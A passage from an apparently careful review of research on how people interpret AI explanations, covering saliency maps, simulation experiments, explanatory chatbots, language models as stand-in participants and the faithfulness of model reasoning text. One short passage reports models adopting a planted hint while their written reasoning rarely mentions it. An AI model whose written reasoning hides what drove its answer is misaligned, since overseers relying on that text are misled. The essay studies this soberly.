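The first row is good evidence that people's beliefs moved roughly as the theory predicts. The other two comparisons establish less. The version in the last row gives similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 the same likelihood, so it would leave the reader in the barn example at 0.70. The theory beats it, which shows that people find a closer match more convincing, but not that the relationship is exponential. Yang and colleagues call their own similarity measure feature-based and the simpler one pixel-based, but both formulas compare maps pixel by pixel,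 so the result in the middle row doesn't show that people compare recognisable parts, such as roofs.

The drawings are another weak point, beyond the general doubt about whether people can mark what they use. People drawing for the true label had to enclose the object, while those drawing for the false label had to enclose what they thought the "robot" had used. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people in the first group because their drawings differed too much from the average. They wanted to remove careless participants, but they may also have removed people who disagreed about what mattered. The theory also predicts only the average answer of a group, not what a particular reader will conclude.

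The idea that people compare explanations with their own has some independent support. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes an "explanation confirmation bias" in which people approve of a saliency map over text because it highlights the words they would have highlighted. Its authors noticed the same bias in themselves when choosing explanations for the paper.

### Projection or trust in the model's accuracy

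People who saw no maps chose the true label 73% of the time. Yang and colleagues interpret this as projection, since people usually find such photographs easy to label. But people would also choose the true label if they expected the network to be right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate how well AI systems perform relative to themselves, which projection alone would not explain.

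Questions with no right answer can separate the two explanations. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make nine economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In one problem, people gave a stranger an average of 27 of their 100 tokens and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction was only 8–20% of the way from the average human choice to the model's choice. In the other, a bet, people risked 32 of their 100 tokens and expected the model to risk 36, but it risked only 12.

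Individual differences are more direct evidence of projection. Someone who gave ten tokens more than average expected the model to give about 3.5 more. People's own generosity also predicted their guesses about a sharing problem they had not faced, so they were not just repeating earlier answers. Another 300 people, who predicted other participants' choices instead of the model's, projected about as strongly. He and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of AI projected less. The study involved no explanations, but it makes the theory's starting point more plausible.

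People also judge how difficult a task is for an AI system by how difficult it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that when an AI system fails a task that is easy for humans, people treat the failure as strong evidence that the system performs badly overall, even though such a failure need not be strong evidence of that.

### Why intuition is needed to spot errors

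The people who predicted ResNet-50's answers knew what barns and flagpoles look like. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked what an explanation could teach someone without such knowledge. Their argument uses three functions of the input, where f gives the true answer, g gives the model's answer, and z indicates whether the two differ. An explanation method has access to g but not to f or z.

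If people cannot see the model's answer, an explanation can help them predict it, because the explanation and the answer both come from g. If they can see the answer, the explanation can't help them find the true answer or recognise an error, because it carries information only about g, and Chen and colleagues assume that the displayed answer is already g's best estimate of the truth. Someone with no intuition about the task should therefore always follow the model, and the person and model together can do no better than the model alone.

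Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with sport, but not whether that connection is correct. Similarly, a map that marks the source credit in the horse picture shows what the classifier relied on, but only someone who knows that a credit is not part of a horse would see this as a reason for doubt.

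People can take an explanation as evidence of an error when it conflicts with their intuitions about relevance or mechanism. An intuition about relevance might be that race should not affect a prediction of reoffending, while one about mechanism might be that more education makes reoffending less likely. Both kinds of intuition can be wrong. For example, the word "Chicago" may seem irrelevant to whether a hotel review is fake, but a model trained on reviews of Chicago hotels treated it as a sign of a fake. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because people who invent a stay are less likely to give details such as the street.

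The proof has a gap, however. An explanation adds nothing for someone who already knows g completely, but these people have seen only one answer. An explanation might show them that the evidence for and against that answer was nearly balanced. They could then suspect an error because they believe that close calls in general often go wrong, even if they have no intuition about the task. The argument is more convincing for a map that shows only where the evidence was.

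### An experiment with hidden feature names

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, though they note that it does not directly test their theorems. Participants saw a person's age and education and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a prediction and a highlight on the more important feature, both made up by the researchers. For 106 participants, the researchers labeled the features only A and B, so that these participants could not use what they knew about income.

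These participants agreed with the predictions 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. This fits the idea that people without intuition rely more on the model. They still rejected 29% of the predictions, although the theory implies they had no good reason to reject any.

Another comparison isolates the effect of the explanation among 70 participants who had said that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. The model predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, or a low income for an older person with little schooling. Participants agreed with these predictions 91% of the time when the explanation highlighted education and 84% of the time when it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the highlight must have caused the difference.

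The prediction affected agreement much more than the explanation did. When the highlight stayed on education but the predictions were reversed, agreement fell from 91% to 22%. People mainly checked whether the prediction matched their own answer. The experiment measured only agreement, so it does not show that intuition helped anybody recognise real errors.

### Features that a map cannot convey

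Both accounts work poorly for features that the reader cannot name or see. If a network relies on a faint pixel pattern, its map may resemble neither of the reader's drawings, and the reader's belief will then stay close to the prior. An intuition about relevance does not help either, because the reader does not know what the pattern is.

Even a visible feature can cause this problem if it is in the same place for every answer. *GANterfactual* describes a pneumonia classifier that depended on how blurry certain areas of the lungs were. A saliency map shows that those areas mattered, but not whether the classifier treated them as blurry or clear. Someone asked to justify "pneumonia" and then "no pneumonia" might mark the same areas both times, so the theory predicts that the map would barely change their belief. People predicted this classifier's answers significantly better from counterfactual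 images, which showed how the X-ray would have to change for the classifier to give the other answer.

Readers may also draw conclusions about the world instead of the model. In two experiments reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, people saw how changing someone's details would change the salary a model predicted. They came to believe more strongly that those details cause higher or lower salaries, although the model had learned only associations. Neither theory includes this kind of inference.

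### Folk psychology and reasoning strategies

Projection is part of a broader habit of explaining machines in the terms people use for one another. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, built an account of explanation on research into these everyday terms, known as folk psychology. They describe a self-driving car that crashes because dirt on its camera makes it read a 20 km/h sign as 50, and it then hits a bump at speed. A reader's account of the crash has several parts:

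- how the car represented the situation (a limit of 50)
- what caused that representation (the sign and the dirt)
- causes that did not affect the representation (the bump)
- a contrast case, in which something was different (with a clean camera, the car would have slowed down)

Most explanation methods supply only some of these parts, and readers may fill in the rest wrongly. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the classifier responds to the country and expect a different result for "Indian". Another may think it responds to the type of food and expect a different result for "fish". Yang and colleagues' theory cannot distinguish these readers, because both would have highlighted the same word.

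Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it leaves the reader with a coherent account of the model, one that further observations do not contradict. They consider faithfulness useful but not necessary. Success can then be tested, but it depends heavily on which examples the reader sees. A reader who believes the tag-reliant classifier recognises horses will find no contradiction as long as every horse picture they see has a tag. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want readers to be able to query the model and try other cases. Their approach covers more kinds of inference than Yang and colleagues' theory, but it does not predict how many readers will make each one.

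A more recent approach starts from what people report doing. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (*CoAX*, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's answers from five facts about an item such as a wine. They turned the strategies they heard into small computer models and fitted these to the answers of 335 other people. Some participants saw attributions, bars showing how strongly each fact counted for or against an answer. Others saw only importance scores, which showed the strength but not the direction.

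Everyone who could see attributions, except those who seemed to answer at random, best fitted a strategy of adding up the bars. With importance scores, 22–35% of sessions best fitted a strategy that ignored the scores, depending on the dataset. Another 3–7% best fitted one that looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the facts. These figures depend on how well the strategy models describe people. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, a plain neural network fitted the answers of people with attributions better than the strategy models did (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

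None of these strategies involved comparing the explanation with one the participant would have given. This is only weak evidence against Yang and colleagues' theory, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics to limit the influence of prior knowledge. Someone who doesn't know which chemical properties make a good wine has few beliefs about them to project onto the model.

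## Experiments on whether people understand the explanations they are given

The people who added up attribution bars in the wine study were doing forward simulation, a test in which a person predicts what a model will answer. The participant sees an input, and usually an explanation, but not the model's answer. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

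*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and then predict the model's answer to a changed version of the input. With the horse classifiers, people might predict the model's label for a new photograph in forward simulation, and for a photograph they have already seen, with the source credit cut out, in counterfactual simulation.

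### How forward simulation differs from other measures

Researchers also measure how much people trust a model, how satisfied they are with an explanation, or joint accuracy, which is how often a person reaches the right answer with the model's help. A person can score well on all of these without understanding the model. Someone who learns that a classifier relies on source credits should trust it less, but can now predict that it will label a picture of a sports car "horse" if the picture has a source credit. Joint accuracy may be high simply because the person can recognise a horse. Bin Rawshan and colleagues argue that people must be able to predict a model before they can work well with it, so they test prediction first.

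Forward simulation can overstate how well people understand a model, because they tend to assume that it will answer as they would. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, a person who names every object correctly and expects the classifier to agree will score 90% without knowing how it works. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how much the explanation improves people's predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) subtracts accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it, so a negative result means that the explanation misled people. Researchers can also include many of the model's errors in the test, or choose a task on which people have no opinion.

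### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Most developers of explanation methods never test whether people understand the explanations. They compute a faithfulness score, for example from an erasure test, and assume that a higher score means a more useful explanation.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin and colleagues tested with 1,150 people whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied the classifier's answers alongside the maps, then predicted its answers for new photographs without maps. The maps helped when the classifier sorted huskies from wolves or identified leaves, but not when it sorted ImageNet photographs. The methods with the best faithfulness scores were not reliably the most useful, and on some datasets they were less useful, possibly because their maps were more complex.

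A comparison between two attribution methods cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their maps can also differ in how scattered or detailed they look.

### Curves with a known rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly controlled faithfulness, which they called "correctness". They showed 200 people curves made of 200 points each. Every curve was a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance, with one extra peak or valley 30 points wide. An extra peak put the curve in class A, and an extra valley put it in class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the extra one was hard to find without help. A heat map over the curve showed where to look.

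Instead of using a real model, the researchers simulated an "AI" that always followed the rule, so they knew exactly what a perfect explanation would highlight. Participants could not rely on prior knowledge because the curves were meaningless.

The researchers made an explanation less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, it covered 21 of the bump's 30 points and 9 points beside it. The maps otherwise looked the same in every group. Even a perfect map did not reveal the answer, because it marked the bump's position but not its direction. Participants had to work out the rule from 20 practice curves, each followed by the AI's answer. They then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more curves without feedback, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

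| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were significantly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Predictions were not significantly worse at 55% than at 70%, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more, which is two extra errors in 20.

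Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation stop mattering. The results fit a simpler account just as well, in which accuracy declines steadily until it nears the level of guessing. Accuracy fell by about 7 points at the first step and 8 at the second, which left it within 5 points of guessing, with almost no room to fall further. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a map with 55% correctness is as good as one with 70% in a task where both are of some use.

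The averages also obscure large differences between participants. With perfect maps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Someone guessing would do that about 0.6% of the time, so nearly all of these people had learned something. Most of the others scored much closer to chance. When the maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the answers at all.

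Because every group saw some kind of map, the study can't show whether the poor maps were merely useless or did harm by drawing attention away from the bump.

### Good predictions and the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who had predicted well with perfect maps, 12 mentioned peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern.

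Some of the nine may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. Someone who checks whether the line climbs inside the highlighted region could predict many answers correctly and call this an upward trend. Others may have learned to use the heat map without accurately understanding the AI. A single written answer can't distinguish these cases, but it shows that a high forward simulation score doesn't prove a person knows which feature the model relies on.

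Some people also described the right rule but did not predict the answers well. At 85% correctness, 17 people described the rule, but only eight of them correctly predicted at least 16 answers. At 100% correctness, 12 of the 14 who described it did. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter is less helpful when the map highlights a spot slightly to one side of the right peak or valley.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the maps were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although most people's predictions were close to guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy in the group with perfect maps (0.28 to 0.43), but in the other groups the correlations were mostly near zero. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have detected most of the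 loss of understanding caused by imperfect maps.

In this experiment the AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. The two can differ, as in the horse pictures, where a map that marks the source credit correctly shows what the classifier used but is wrong about what identifies a horse. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately, which would show whether readers notice when an explanation accurately describes a bad rule.

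### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who draws conclusions outside its scope. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people and two models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Both models were simple enough to explain exactly, so errors in the explanations could not have caused any misunderstanding. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another about something it did not settle.

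Feature importance and pictures of the boundary between the model's answers were the easiest formats to understand, but people also over-interpreted them most often. Diagrams of the model's structure and counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to the input that would alter the answer, were harder to follow but misled fewer people. Participants who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

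Three of the same researchers later ran the interviews behind *Explanation Navigator*, with nine people who had no training in machine learning. A model had given an applicant, Alex, a score of 31 for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations in turn:

- an importance chart, with a bar for how much each fact about Alex raised or lowered the score
- a counterfactual explanation
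- a set of ICE curves (short for individual conditional expectation), each showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same

Participants answered four questions for each explanation, using only that explanation: which facts mattered most, whether a given fact helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four.

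People correctly read what the explanations showed, but when an explanation didn't contain the answer, they usually made one up. All nine participants judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves, and one explained that the fact with the steepest curve must have affected the score most. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual explanation were the most important. Four used the bars in the importance chart to decide whether increasing a fact's value would help.

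An invented model shows why the steepest curve can be a poor guide. Suppose

score = 2 × payment record + 0.5 × account age

and the average applicant has a payment record of 10 and an account age of 50. Alex has 10 for both. The curve for payment record is four times as steep, but Alex's record is average, so it contributes 2 × (10 − 10) = 0 compared with the average applicant. Account age contributes 0.5 × (10 − 50) = −20. The curve shows what a change would do, while the importance chart shows how Alex's current values affected the score.

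More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, many picked a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One person inferred importance from the ICE curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to judge importance. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation helped only slightly more, because it never told people why their first inference was wrong.

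### Telling readers what a chart leaves out

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when a chart cannot answer their question. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which fact matters most, the chatbot explains why the curve cannot show this. It then presents an importance chart and explains why that chart can.

The researchers tested the chatbot on 316 people, who saw either importance charts or ICE curves. For each format, one group had the chart and a short note about what it shows, another had a restricted chatbot that stated the chart's limits but offered no second explanation, and the last had the full chatbot. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and 77.5% of their questions were outside the chart's scope.

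Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four could be answered from the chart, and the correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Chart and note | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance chart, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Importance chart, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
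| Importance chart, out of scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, out of scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

(The overall scores for the importance chart do not quite fit the rows below them. Four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7% average 44.3%, not 49.3%, and the last column should give 71.6%. The separate rows are the safer guide.)

Without a chatbot, people shown ICE curves recognised only about one in six of the questions the curves could not answer. Stating the curves' limits roughly doubled that share, and adding a second explanation nearly doubled it again. Xuan and colleagues think the second explanation helps because it gives people a contrast with the first and answers the question that led them to over-interpret it.

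Among people with importance charts, those who were told only the limits rated the chart as less detailed than those without a chatbot did, although it was the same chart. The rating recovered among those who had the full chatbot.

### Whether readers only learned to say "cannot tell"

Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would score 60% on this test, better than either group without a chatbot. The overall score could therefore rise because people chose "cannot tell" more often, whether or not it was the right answer.

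People got better at telling answerable questions from out-of-scope ones, because their scores also rose on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" is wrong. With importance charts, the score on these questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%, and with ICE curves the full chatbot raised it by 13.4 points. If people with importance charts had only learned to switch to "cannot tell" at random, they would have had to switch on about 52% of questions to raise their out-of-scope score from 28.7% to 65.7%. Their score on answerable questions would then have fallen to about a third.

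What they learned may still be quite narrow. The test used five types of question, and participants had probably asked the chatbot several of them a few minutes earlier. A person could remember that ICE curves don't show importance without knowing why, and then make a similar mistake with an unfamiliar chart. The study did not test other formats or retest people later.

Practice may explain part of the gain over the groups without a chatbot, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. It cannot explain the gap between the two chatbot groups, which spent almost the same amount of time. Even with the full chatbot, people answered more than a third of the out-of-scope questions incorrectly.

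### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers give the explanations to language models instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies for 14 models and checked whether each model ranked the types of explanation as people had. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for the weakest model to 0.88 for the strongest.

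Their argument for comparing rankings is that a model can be wrong about how well people will do and still put two explanations in the right order. Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the model's error in reproducing it. The order of explanations i and j is certain to survive if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another, while a language model used as a stand-in for them scores 80% and 78%. The model's scores are 16 and 19 points too high, but they still rank the explanations correctly because these errors differ by 3 points, less than the 5-point gap between the human scores. If the human scores were 1 point apart, the same errors would reverse the ranking. Stand-ins are therefore least reliable when two explanations are about equally good, which is often the case a developer most wants to settle.

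The average of 0.65 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. A random order of three conditions would correlate positively with any given ranking half the time. The human rankings may be uncertain too. In one study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% under the three conditions, and the confidence intervals for the language models don't account for uncertainty in that order.

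A more basic problem is that a language model may ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, including one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task description and the category names scored above 70%. To do that, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any explanation. Adding explanations improved its predictions only slightly.

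The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty". Language models had the same average score, 0.712, with both.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" stops a language model from answering directly, but creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only named the category the classifier had chosen. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real method because it revealed which category each label stood for. They recommend including such an empty explanation as a control, using several language models, and adding extra examples of the classifier's errors.

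People can also give their own answer without using the explanation. Researchers can avoid this by choosing tasks on which people have no answer of their own, as Baer and colleagues did, but such tasks are harder to find for a language model trained on much of what people have written. Kenny and colleagues took a similar precaution in their teaching task, replacing a well-known formula for blood alcohol with invented data and unnamed features.

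Language models used in place of human participants also tend to show effects that people do not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison of language models with the results of 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models do not react as people do when a small rewording changes what a question means. A language model may help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but its success with an explanation is poor evidence that people will understand it.

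### When explanations help

A meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI assistance found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions (cited in Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025, *Explanations are a Means to an End*). About half of the studies provided explanations.

Guo and colleagues also prove why there is often little to gain. Let R be the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with some information. If a program computes the explanation Z from the input X and the model's answer Ŷ, then

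R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

All the information in the explanation is already in the input and the answer, so it can help only people who miss something relevant in them, as real people do. In one example, a doctor gets 1 point for ordering a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for ordering none. With hospital data, a doctor who used each patient's information perfectly would score about 0.12 points more than one who treated every patient alike. No explanation could add more than that, and if doctors already achieve most of this gain, even a very good explanation will barely raise the score.

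The evidence is more encouraging when the goal is to understand a model. The saliency maps that Colin and colleagues tested helped people learn how some classifiers behaved. Nearly half of the people given perfect maps in Baer and colleagues' study learned to predict the AI. The full chatbot made people much better at judging what they could learn from a chart. These successes depended on the classifier, how correct the explanation was and whether anybody pointed out its limits.

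The best format for an explanation also depends on the model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how models would classify wines or mushrooms from six facts about each. Some people saw weights, which a reader multiplies by the facts and adds up; some saw a tree of if-then rules; and others saw both. Weights helped most with the wines, where the facts had roughly linear effects, while rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear.

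People could follow the rules easily enough while they could see them but found them harder to recall afterwards, and their accuracy fell significantly when the tree was no longer shown. They also found it harder to change an item so that the model would give a different answer than to predict the model's answer for an unchanged item. An explanation that helps people while they can see it may therefore be of little use when they have to remember it or act on it.

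Explanations can also help if they name what the model has detected instead of only marking where it is. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations in a real self-driving car and found that they helped drivers predict what it would do. The system explains the car's behaviour using familiar concepts. For example, an illustration published by MIT News shows a car at a crossing with the message "approaching pedestrians". With a heat map of the same scene, the driver would have to guess whether the car was reacting to the people or to the stripes on the road. This approach relies on concepts the driver already has, so it would not work for a faint pixel pattern that nobody has a word for.

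## How people read the reasoning and answers of language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and many now write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning text contains what a person might say while working through a problem, such as a plan, a calculation or a doubt, so it is natural to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

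A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the question and everything written so far. The reasoning text is therefore part of the input to the answer, whereas researchers compute a saliency map afterwards. But the model also does a lot of arithmetic between one token and the next, and none of it appears in the text.

As with saliency maps, whether the text is faithful to the computation behind the answer is a separate question from whether readers understand how the model uses the text.

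Many researchers treat reasoning text as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used such text. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the text reflecting the computation of the model that wrote it. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

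One test of a model's written reasoning is to add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yanda Chen and others added an answer to the prompt. The models usually adopted that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Written reasoning can therefore leave out something decisive, though the steps it does include may still have affected the answer. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

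Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it has written anything. *MicroLens* (2026) does this with a "lens", which translates a model's internal numbers into the words they make more likely. When Gemma-3-4B, a small model, read a question whose answer was Canberra, the lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. In this single example, the model did not need the written steps to find the answer.

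In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a model's final answer after each step of its reasoning. Models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The remaining steps left the answer's probability unchanged, though they may read like careful checking.

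Another common test is to put mistakes into a finished reasoning text and see whether the model's answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that a model reading a finished text may mainly follow the sentence that states the answer. The answer could then stay the same when a calculation is corrupted, even if the model had needed that calculation while writing.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

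Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences influence later ones. They had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write reasoning for 15 school arithmetic problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted it, kept everything else up to the later sentence, and had the model write that later sentence again. With q for the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ for the sentences so far and M for the sentence the model writes next, sentence c influences sentence t if

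M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The models always chose the most probable next token, so chance could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

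Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his total weekly distance. The task is to pick which of four earlier sentences influenced the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are an opening remark about James doing sprints, a restatement of the numbers, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and a proposal to look at the components first. The third option was the influential one, although the restatement seems the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. Without the third option, the model began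 its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the restatement did not change the target, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

On average, people chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. Agreement among readers was not a reliable guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and it was the right one only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40%. With 25 questions, 42% is impossible, since ten correct choices make 40% and eleven make 44%.)

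The average also combines very different scores for the two models, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. People did clearly better than guessing on DeepSeek-R1 and somewhat worse on Qwen-3, where the sentences that looked influential tended not to be. Each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so the choice of questions may explain part of the gap.

### Changed wording and changed solutions

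The experiment shows that people are poor at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solves the problem, because Levy and colleagues recorded whether the next sentence changed but not whether the answer did. In the sprint example, the original sentence and its replacement could both lead to 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres.

Some deletions changed more than the wording. In a problem about buying 16 glasses, DeepSeek-R1 calculated a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see," the model stated the total without checking it. Few readers would expect deleting such an empty phrase to have that effect.

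Deleting one sentence at a time also misses the model's use of information that appears twice. If the model can read the 60 metres in either the problem or the restatement, removing the restatement changes nothing, even if the model normally uses it. Someone who chose the restatement could be right that the model uses it and wrong only about the effect of deleting it. Barez and colleagues add that deletion can create a text the model would never have written, so a change in its output may come from the oddness of the text rather than the loss of the sentence.

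Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer instead. They had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The difference is the step's advantage:

advantage = P(same answer, after the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

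In the model's reasoning about one geometry problem, two sentences about possible mistakes look equally important. The first is about checking the problem setup, and it did not change the probability. The second identifies a sign error in the coordinates of one point, and it raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Advantage can also miss a step that the answer depends on. If a model would write "3 × 60 = 180" in every continuation, that step has an advantage of zero. This matters for another of the paper's findings. When Qwen3-1.7B used its longer "thinking" mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But they estimated the likelihood of success by letting the model go on reasoning,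 so the result shows that success was predictable, not that the reasoning was unnecessary.

They also found that fewer responses to easy problems contained a step that mattered. One of their easiest collections was GSM8K, the source of Levy and colleagues' problems. The 80 readers therefore probably saw reasoning that mattered less than reasoning on hard problems does.

Readers may have difficulty partly because the wording does not fully reveal which steps matter. Results from Du and colleagues suggest this, although they tested language models rather than people. They asked the models to identify the important steps from the wording. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the noise ceiling. A model trained specifically for the task came close to the ceiling on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but not on those that ended in a correct one.

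### Reasoning that trains models and reasoning that people can follow

The reasoning that helps a model most can be unpleasant for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. They compared four kinds of training text: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations produced by a program. The raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

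They then showed each kind of text to a different group of 25 people. (The methods section gives a total of 100 people, and the introduction 125.) Readers gave the raw reasoning about 3.4 out of 5 for being predictable, understandable and complete, while the other kinds mostly scored between 4.2 and 4.9. They also rated the raw reasoning the most mentally demanding, at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the program's derivations. Those derivations were the easiest to follow on most questions but among the least useful for training.

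DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is often long-winded, which could explain both results if the extra text gives a model more to learn from but also gives people more to read. The participants only rated the texts, so the study did not measure how well they understood them. Still, it shows that developers who choose reasoning text for its training value may end up with text that is harder for people to read.

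### Whether explanations create false trust

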